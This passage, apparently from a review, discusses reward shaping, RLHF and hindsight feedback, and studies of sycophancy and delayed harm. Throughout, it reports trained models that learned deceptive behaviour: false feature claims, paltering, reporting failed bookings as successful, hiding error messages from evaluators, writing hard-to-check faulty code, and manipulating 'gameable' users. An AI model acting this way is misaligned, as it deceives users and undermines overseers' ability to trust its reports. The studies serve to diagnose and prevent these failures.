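The guarantee also limits how much the bonus can help methods like GRPO. With γ = 1 and one total score per rollout, every attempt from the same starting point receives the same total bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Eight failed attempts would still have equal scores. A trainer who wants the total score to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt has to give up the guarantee.

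Hu and colleagues reward each change in the potential but deliberately do not set the final potential to zero, so the total reward is 1 for passing plus 0.25 × Φ(final state), with Φ between 0 and 1. A successful rollout earns 1.25, while a failed one earns at most 0.25. A policy that always fails can still average a higher reward than one that sometimes succeeds. For example, a policy that passes 10% of the time and makes no progress otherwise averages 0.125, while one that always gets 90% of the way but never passes averages 0.225. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible.

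Another version rewarded the agent every turn for its current level of progress instead of for the change. This treats a sign of likely success as success and rewards it repeatedly. More rollouts ran out of context before submitting, and the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Those figures are consistent with a drop from two solved tasks to one in a set of 18, so the fall is weak evidence by itself, but the theory does predict longer rollouts.

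*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards software agents for changes in potential, based on milestones such as finding relevant files and repairing tests. An agent earns no more credit for finding a file when it rereads it, and if it breaks working code, it is penalized before it can earn anything for the repair. This prevents agents from accumulating reward by repeating the same steps, but they can still exploit anything the milestones fail to measure, so the paper's conclusion that such rewards "naturally prevent reward hacking" is too broad.

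### When a model judges the progress

Hu and colleagues could measure progress reliably because they built each task from a correct answer, which they damaged and hid. Their scoring program compares the agent's files with the original at each stage, and before accepting a task they check that 14 attempts to cheat all score zero. Most real tasks have no such hidden answer. Trainers often use a process reward model instead, which scores each step rather than only the final answer. Some of these models learn from human labels. Math-Shepherd creates labels automatically by running several continuations from each step and marking the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. Other trainers ask a language model to judge each step.

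These scores usually don't cancel out. If a judge awards 0.1 points for every sensible-looking step, 100 such steps earn 10 points, whether or not the agent finishes the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending, and that even a one-off bonus for a milestone can change which course of action scores best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends using the judge's score as a potential, so that the judge's mistakes cannot change which policy is best. The score must be properly bounded, and the paper warns that the guarantee fails if more than about 1% of the judge's scores are malformed or out of range.

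Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, show how such a reward can go wrong. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, using tools that let it inspect footage and assemble the trailers. One version learned only from the score of the finished trailer. Another also received a judge's score for every turn, with a fixed weight of 0.5. In a third, this weight fell from 0.5 to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates.

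| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on longest tasks | Attempts cut off | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Finished work only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Judge's score, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Judge's score, weight falling to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising after the 30th update while the scores for finished work fell. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which are good habits for an editor. But it often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of budget. On choosing which shots to include, it scored 0.482, worse than the untrained model's 0.657. (The same split can open up over much longer periods: in one test, daily measures of stocking improved while profit over 90 days fell.)

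Phasing out the judge kept much of the early benefit. The gain was largest on the longest tasks, where good and bad turns were most mixed and a single score for the whole attempt was least informative. Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to grade the finished work on those tasks, though not the same model that judged the turns. They compared only one training run of each kind, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary across repeated runs.

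Trainers can instead withhold intermediate rewards unless the final result is correct. *OpenReward* (2025) does this when training a model to check long pieces of work with search tools. The model searched too much without this condition, and too little when trainers rewarded only the final verdict. The condition ties tool use to success, but it removes the main advantage of intermediate rewards, because a group of failed attempts again earns nothing.

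Sometimes progress is measured by little more than the agent's own report. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit when a program prints messages such as "loaded data". A program that fails completely scores −10, and each expected message adds 0.1. The paper uses a separate copy of the language model to insert the messages, because the agent could otherwise earn credit by printing them without doing the work.

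Zhang describes another safeguard, called PURE, which values a state by the lowest score among its future steps instead of the sum of their scores. Suppose a judge gives three steps scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Adding a fourth step scored 0.9 raises the sum from 1.9 to 2.8, but the minimum stays at 0.1. An agent therefore can't offset a harmful step by adding steps that score well. This works only if the judge recognises the harmful step, which is difficult when the damage has yet to appear.

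### When partial credit holds learning back

An agent can get stuck on partial credit even if the trainer measures it accurately. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of their model in which they had first suppressed the correct answer. With partial credit, its average reward rose steadily to about 0.6, so anyone watching only the reward would have seen improvement. But the model never solved the problem in 128 test attempts. They interpret the rise in reward as the model relearning the intermediate steps.

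They found a milder version of the problem when they trained models to produce an exact quotation. For a model that rarely produced the quotation, rewarding similarity to it raised the success rate to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for an exact-match reward. But a model that already knew the quotation did better with the exact-match reward, probably because the similarity reward scored near misses almost as highly as the exact quotation.

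*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how mediocre results can stall learning. In the simplest case it studies, the push towards an output equals the output's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and everything else earns −1. If the model starts out producing the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, the average reward is −0.44. The push towards the best output is then 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times stronger.

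As the mediocre output takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best output's advantage shrinks to 0.2, and by then the model hardly ever produces it. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the trainer instead gives the mediocre output a less accurate reward of −1, the model moves directly towards the best output and learns faster.

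This leads them to divide reward errors into three kinds:

- Harmful errors include giving a high reward to a bad output, which is what happens when a patch with a hidden fault passes its tests. A middling reward for a bad output can also do harm, by attracting the model and delaying its progress.
- Benign errors have little effect on learning. Usually this is because the mistaken reward is still below the model's average, or because the model almost never produces the output. The guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly as training continues.
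- Beneficial errors speed up learning, as when a trainer gives a low reward to a mediocre output that would otherwise have attracted the model.

The proofs assume a single prompt, exactly calculated updates, and a model much simpler than a neural network, so Shang and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could teach the model only the easy one, while a reward given only for following both could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some exceptions, one instruction started out much easier, yet partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

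These results are compatible with the success of partial credit on Clay and colleagues' mathematics problem. An all-or-nothing reward can reinforce only complete successes, so when those are very rare, partial credit may be the only usable signal. Once most groups contain a complete success, partial credit is less useful and can hinder the model's progress. A trainer can estimate both rates before training by sampling the model's attempts. But if an agent's failures appear only after the tests finish, the sample would count patches with hidden faults as complete successes.

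## What does RLHF teach when ratings come before consequences?

An agent's description of its patch can change a person's rating but not the result of a test suite. People who rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it have to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just told them what to expect.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that RLHF goes systematically wrong when ratings come before consequences. The value of advice usually depends on what happens after somebody follows it. If people rate a chatbot at the end of the conversation, training rewards it for raising their expectations, whether or not those expectations are met. To fix this, the paper proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

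### Foresight and hindsight value

Let m be the chatbot's message, a the choice the customer makes after reading it, s a possible state of the world, and u(s, a) how well that choice turns out in that state. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating measure

Foresight value = sum over s of b(s | m) × u(s, a)

Hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × u(s, a)

Here b(s | m) is the probability the customer assigns to state s after reading the message. P(s) is the probability of s according to a source that has not seen the message, such as a simulator. A message can raise the foresight value by leading to a better choice or by making the customer more optimistic about the same choice. It can raise the hindsight value only by leading to a better choice.

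In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Set B costs $1,010, but the shop does not list its resolution. Set C costs $1,438 and has 8K. They score a purchase as −1 if the item lacks the required feature. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that B has 8K.

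| Chatbot's message | Customer buys | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B has 8K" | B | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| "C has 8K, and B's resolution is unknown" | C | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Foresight favours the false claim, because a customer who believes it expects a perfect purchase. Hindsight favours the honest message by a wide margin.

A simulator may get the probability wrong. If it puts the chance that B has 8K at 40%, the hindsight values become −0.20 and 0.88, so the honest message still scores higher. The order reverses only if the estimate is above about 87%. As long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation, the chatbot can't raise that estimate by exaggerating, so even imperfect simulations can help. But a simulator with a strong and consistent bias would still teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong things. And in RLHS the evaluator sees the conversation as well as the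 outcome, so a charming reply might still earn a better rating than it deserves.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that remains if the evaluator sees only N steps of consequences. The error in comparing two policies is at most γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 18 with no hindsight and about 0.09 after 50 steps. The limit shrinks because later rewards are discounted more heavily. With γ = 1 the formula gives no limit, so the proof offers little reassurance about serious harm that arrives after the simulation stops.

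### Training with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three settings: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each conversation, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three options. The chatbot could see a table with eight features of each option, some marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask the chatbot about the features.

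The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two conversations it preferred. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,200 separate test cases. Under "partial hindsight", the simulated customer learned only some facts about the result, such as whether the purchased item had the required feature. Under "oracle hindsight", it received full information.

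The researchers trained some chatbots with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a reward model, and others with DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the online shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
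| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, since no other result scores below zero. Yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. Hindsight reduced the gap between satisfaction and utility from 1.68 to 0.23. In the last row, the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself. Its simulations were less accurate, but most of the benefit remained, as the theory predicts. With Llama-3-8B, immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight raised utility.

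Partial hindsight had its own limitation, because the simulated outcome showed whether a purchase worked but gave no information about the alternatives. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only one that qualified, although its table listed another at $770. The customer would later find that the racks adjusted and be satisfied, without learning about the cheaper machine. This purchase scores 0.81 on the utility scale, and nothing in the simulated outcome would discourage the chatbot from omitting the cheaper model.

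The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from timing. The chatbot's table already showed during the conversation that the feature was missing, so an evaluator with that table could have caught the false claim immediately. RLHS gave the evaluator better information, which happened to come from a later outcome. The result is therefore good evidence that informed ratings help, but weaker evidence about harms that nobody could have detected at the time.

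### What happened to the chatbots' claims

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the chatbots trained on immediate ratings. The title uses the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. For the cheapest item in each case, the researchers varied whether the chatbot's table listed the desired feature as present, absent or unknown. The table below shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the item had the feature.

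| What the chatbot's table listed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the chatbot's claim that an item had a feature was useful evidence that it did. After RLHF, the chatbot made that claim in most cases, whether or not the item had it. The association between the facts and the claims, on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

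The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had mainly weakened the link between what the model believed and what it claimed, rather than confusing it about the facts. Multiple-choice probabilities are only a rough guide to what a model represents internally, but the result fits the theory, since immediate ratings gave the chatbot an incentive to stop reporting the truth but not to lose track of it.

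Some of the misleading statements were literally true. The researchers call this paltering, as when a seller praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. In a regression on customers' results, paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it, when it had the largest loss among the four kinds of misleading language they studied. A check that looks only for false statements would miss it.

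*Machine Bullshit* used the same group's models and marketplace, so it extends the original finding but does not replicate it independently. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language became only about 8% to 10% more frequent after RLHF, so the marketplace seems to have been unusually likely to produce the effect.

### When 200 people learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one on partial hindsight. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios by choosing what to ask, and the chatbot answered with replies generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

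| Average result | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' average immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. A developer who compared the chatbots on those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either. But ratings given after the outcome differed by more than a point. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but not for the RLHF one.

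The differences are large, and RLHS did better consistently across the scenarios. But ten scenarios with scripted replies are a small sample of each chatbot's behaviour, even with 100 people per chatbot. The purchases were imaginary, and the median session lasted just under five minutes. The study therefore shows how people's opinions change when they learn a result, but not what they would think after living with a bad purchase for a month.

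The training feedback came from a simulated customer, so it matters how closely that customer resembles real ones. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios, and the model simulating the customer shared the majority's preference in all ten. Its choices of what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in eighteen attempts.

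The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a collection of tests of trustworthiness, average accuracy on four tests for made-up information was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. Most of the improvement came from answering questions and summarising text. The RLHS chatbot also refused 71% of requests for private email addresses, compared with 62% for the original model and 58% for the RLHF chatbot. It was more accurate than the RLHF chatbot on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers from language models. On question answering in HaluEval, another test of made-up information, RLHF lowered accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, while RLHS left it nearly unchanged at 0.58.

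These results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, and they cover only one kind of decision, a single purchase whose result is easy to define. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions with several stages and complicated causes. An agent that maintains software for months makes many such decisions.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

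*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already described the general problem in theory, by studying evaluators who cannot see everything an agent does. These evaluators infer what happened from the part they can see, then rate the work by the value they expect it to have. Ordinary RLHF treats their ratings as if they had seen everything, so the agent learns to maximise how valuable its work appears.

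For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

where an overestimate is the amount by which a rollout looks better than it is, and an underestimate the amount by which it looks worse. Suppose policy X looks better than policy Y but is actually worse. X must then make up the difference through the last two terms, so evaluators must overestimate X more than Y, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their theorem states that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly best, and rejects one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of the two.

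For example, the best agent may do work worth 10 that looks worth only 8, because some of it goes unseen. A second agent does work worth 7 but makes it look worth 9 by hiding its errors, which is deceptive inflation. A third does work worth 9 and uses the rest of its effort to display every detail, so its work also looks worth 9. This is overjustification, and it gives nobody a false impression of the agent. RLHF favors the second and third agents over the best one.

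Lang and colleagues illustrate both cases with an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If an installation fails silently, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried. An evaluator who rarely suspects hiding will rate the silent log above one that shows an error, so the agent learns to discard errors. In another version, a successful installation also leaves no message. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence then teaches the agent to produce unwanted long logs.

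The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that people choose according to their expected values. It shows what must happen if RLHF picks the wrong policy, but not how often RLHF picks the wrong one. Evaluators who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would avoid the problem, because they would mark silent logs down by the right amount, but Lang and colleagues consider such evaluators unrealistic.

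A developer might instead adjust RLHF to account for the evaluator's limited view. In four small tests, this version found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the evaluator would mind this. The same ambiguity was present in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues describe as luck.

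In the software example, the error occurs immediately, in a place where the evaluator does not look. Liang and colleagues also distinguish such evaluators, who misjudge the present, from the customers in their paper, who mispredict the future. In both cases, training rewards what people believe rather than what is true, but waiting fixes the software case only if the failed installation eventually causes trouble that somebody notices.

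### Evaluators short of time and information

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers compared results on 250 questions per task before and after RLHF, using models with 7 billion parameters.

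For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-rating site and one trained on people's judgments of similar answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this weak verifier, a quick check that can be fooled, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. To judge whether a program was correct, they used the full set of tests, an average of 34 per problem, as the strong verifier.

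| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The faulty programs had become harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

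A later critique has considerably weakened the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. Under these conditions, a model can learn only to sound correct.

They repeated the training for one of the three rows, the general reward model, with full stories and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas originally it had fallen as reward rose. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as reward rose. The original decline therefore looks fragile even when the stories are short and hidden.

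Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. Many do, but the paper had not mentioned this design choice, and developers would normally avoid training on questions that can't be answered. Neither team varied the time limit, so the experiments do not show how much of the effect comes from haste.

The programming result has fared better, partly because nobody has retested it. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short in that experiment, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the training or repeat any of the human evaluations. Still, this row is the closest match to the empty-list bug, because the reward came from tests too simple to expose the fault, and people who then wrote their own simple tests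 often missed it too.

### Training on users' approval

Unlike paid evaluators, users usually have a stake in the answer, and the model has some information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and was then trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

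In one of the four settings, the chatbot tries to book a ticket with a tool that returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded. This is an overclaim in the sense used here, because the chatbot's own record contained the error. In the other three settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in conversations about personal problems, to leave out the risks when advising users on trying something harmful for the first time, and to agree with extreme opinions when discussing political questions. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

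The researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Average ratings would not have exposed the harm either, because the affected users approved of the chatbot's responses.

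Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to improve the conversations about personal problems, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the false reports of success, but the chatbot still had an incentive to avoid bad ratings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

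These experiments used only simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward harmful replies. The researchers also describe the setting about first-time harmful actions as unrealistic. The results therefore show what training can do with such ratings, but not how common they are. The booking case depends least on the assumption that users reward harm, because nobody can mark down an error they don't know about. But a traveller with no ticket would eventually find out, and a rating collected after the departure date would be very different.

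In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how general the pattern is. They adapted three of the settings and used GRPO to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They measured how much more harmful the replies to gameable users became. Larger models behaved better in the conversations about personal problems, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They behaved worse in the other two settings, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72.

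Further tests linked the reversal to details of the setting, including whether the prompt cast the chatbot as a therapist and whether the chatbot had to infer from writing style which users were gameable. Larger models may be better at that inference. Because there were only 11 models, all old and from a few families, the change of sign matters more than the exact correlations.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that some models earned high ratings from gameable users with safe replies, for instance by improving their tone. They argue that GRPO's small groups make this outcome more likely, because training can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produces one fairly often. Williams and colleagues used a method that picks the replies with the most extreme ratings from a much larger pool, so a single unusual reply can enter the training data. This suggests that the way training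 samples and selects replies matters, as well as when they are rated.

Excessive agreement with users has also appeared outside the laboratory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

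## Does harm surface late in real use?

OpenAI has published dates for both when it approved a GPT-4o update and when problems with it appeared. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

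Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions.

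The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The flattery problem came to light about three days after the launch, though testers had been uneasy before the launch. A test for flattery could have exposed it on the first day, so the delay came mostly from not testing for it. OpenAI gives no data on what happened later to people who had acted on the model's encouragement. It also published no experiment separating the effect of the new reward signal from the effects of the other changes, so the estimate of how much the signal contributed is the company's own.

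OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more emphasis on time than the later one did. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. The later account added tests for sycophancy before each release, an early trial for users who opt in, and a commitment to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly. Measuring long-term satisfaction may not help much, because a user flattered into a false belief could stay satisfied for years.

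### Ratings before and after people act

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for this kind of harm. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

A transcript seldom shows what a user really values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. For example, if a user asks whether their partner is manipulative and the chatbot agrees without question, the conversation has this potential even if the partner really is manipulative.

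A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations to which the question hardly applied, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as a match even if the human chose "mild" or "severe", so the rates are rough.

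Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study. The table shows them beside figures for users' approval, which come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where the user seemed to have been affected |
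|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

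Approval fell after people acted. In a typical case, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' experiment, the RLHF chatbot's ratings fell once shoppers learned the outcome.

But the evidence is much weaker. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations instead of following the same people over time, so they did not observe anyone's rating fall. The classifier also identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Some of the reversal therefore comes from the measurement itself, as the paper partly acknowledges.

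We would also need follow-up to find out how often the advice worked. The data don't record the outcome when a user sends the message, makes peace with their sister and never mentions it again, or when a user loses a friend and never returns to the chatbot. Even when a user reports a disaster, the transcript can't show whether they would have sent an angry message anyway. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm to beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations and to actions in 0.018%, and they think both figures are probably underestimates.

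The exception in the first row is more troubling than the reversal. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or prepared public announcements because of them. Most still believed the theories, and on average such users still approved of the conversations. Waiting a month for their ratings would not necessarily help, because hindsight feedback works only if the evaluator learns what happened. These users saw the consequences but did not recognise them as harm, so someone else would have to check the outcomes.

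It is also unclear how much this approval affects training. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic-style preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Giving it more replies to select from didn't substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering selections. Unlike users, who apparently favoured such replies, the preference model didn't favour them, but it offered no real protection against them either. The model that graded the replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect.

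### Trials that followed people for weeks

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot causes a later change, because they assign people to versions at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions "relationship-seeking", with more humour, simulated emotion and interest in the user, and others more formal and distant.

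After the first conversation, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warmer versions and grew to like the colder ones. But users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap widened over the month. The warmer versions still had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

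Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. This classification is a statistical profile from a general population and falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction.

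The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. The ratings support this, but the warmer chatbots stayed ahead throughout the trial. A developer who had waited four weeks to collect ratings would still have chosen them, though by a smaller margin. If both trends had continued in straight lines after the trial ended, the lead would have disappeared after about twelve more conversations.

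People found moderately warm versions the most appealing. The typical chatbot released in 2025 was about halfway between Llama's default and that level, and relationship-seeking behaviour had been increasing across 100 models since 2023. Optimizing for immediate appeal would be expected to produce this trend, but other changes in training could also have caused it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly in a three-week trial with 1,364 American participants. Three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot.

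Session after session, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt better and more understood than those who talked to the neutral one. They also found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. But over the same three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

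This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing approval now and harm elsewhere. But the harm is small, about a fifth of a point, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure. Of their four primary outcomes, only participants' preference for advice from people over advice from the chatbot changed significantly, becoming weaker. Participants' sense that other people understood them, their intellectual humility and their opinion of themselves did not differ significantly from those of the neutral group. The researchers had also chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, or had already done it, so that agreement was likely to matter.

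People do seem to follow this kind of advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites earlier evidence that sycophantic advice can make people less willing to act for others' benefit.

Repeated use can also do some good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a system meant to support students' well-being, found that loneliness and belonging changed slightly more favourably among its users than in the comparison group. The standardised effects were only 0.03 and 0.04, smaller than the harms that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but they suggest that a chatbot's purpose matters as well as the length of exposure.

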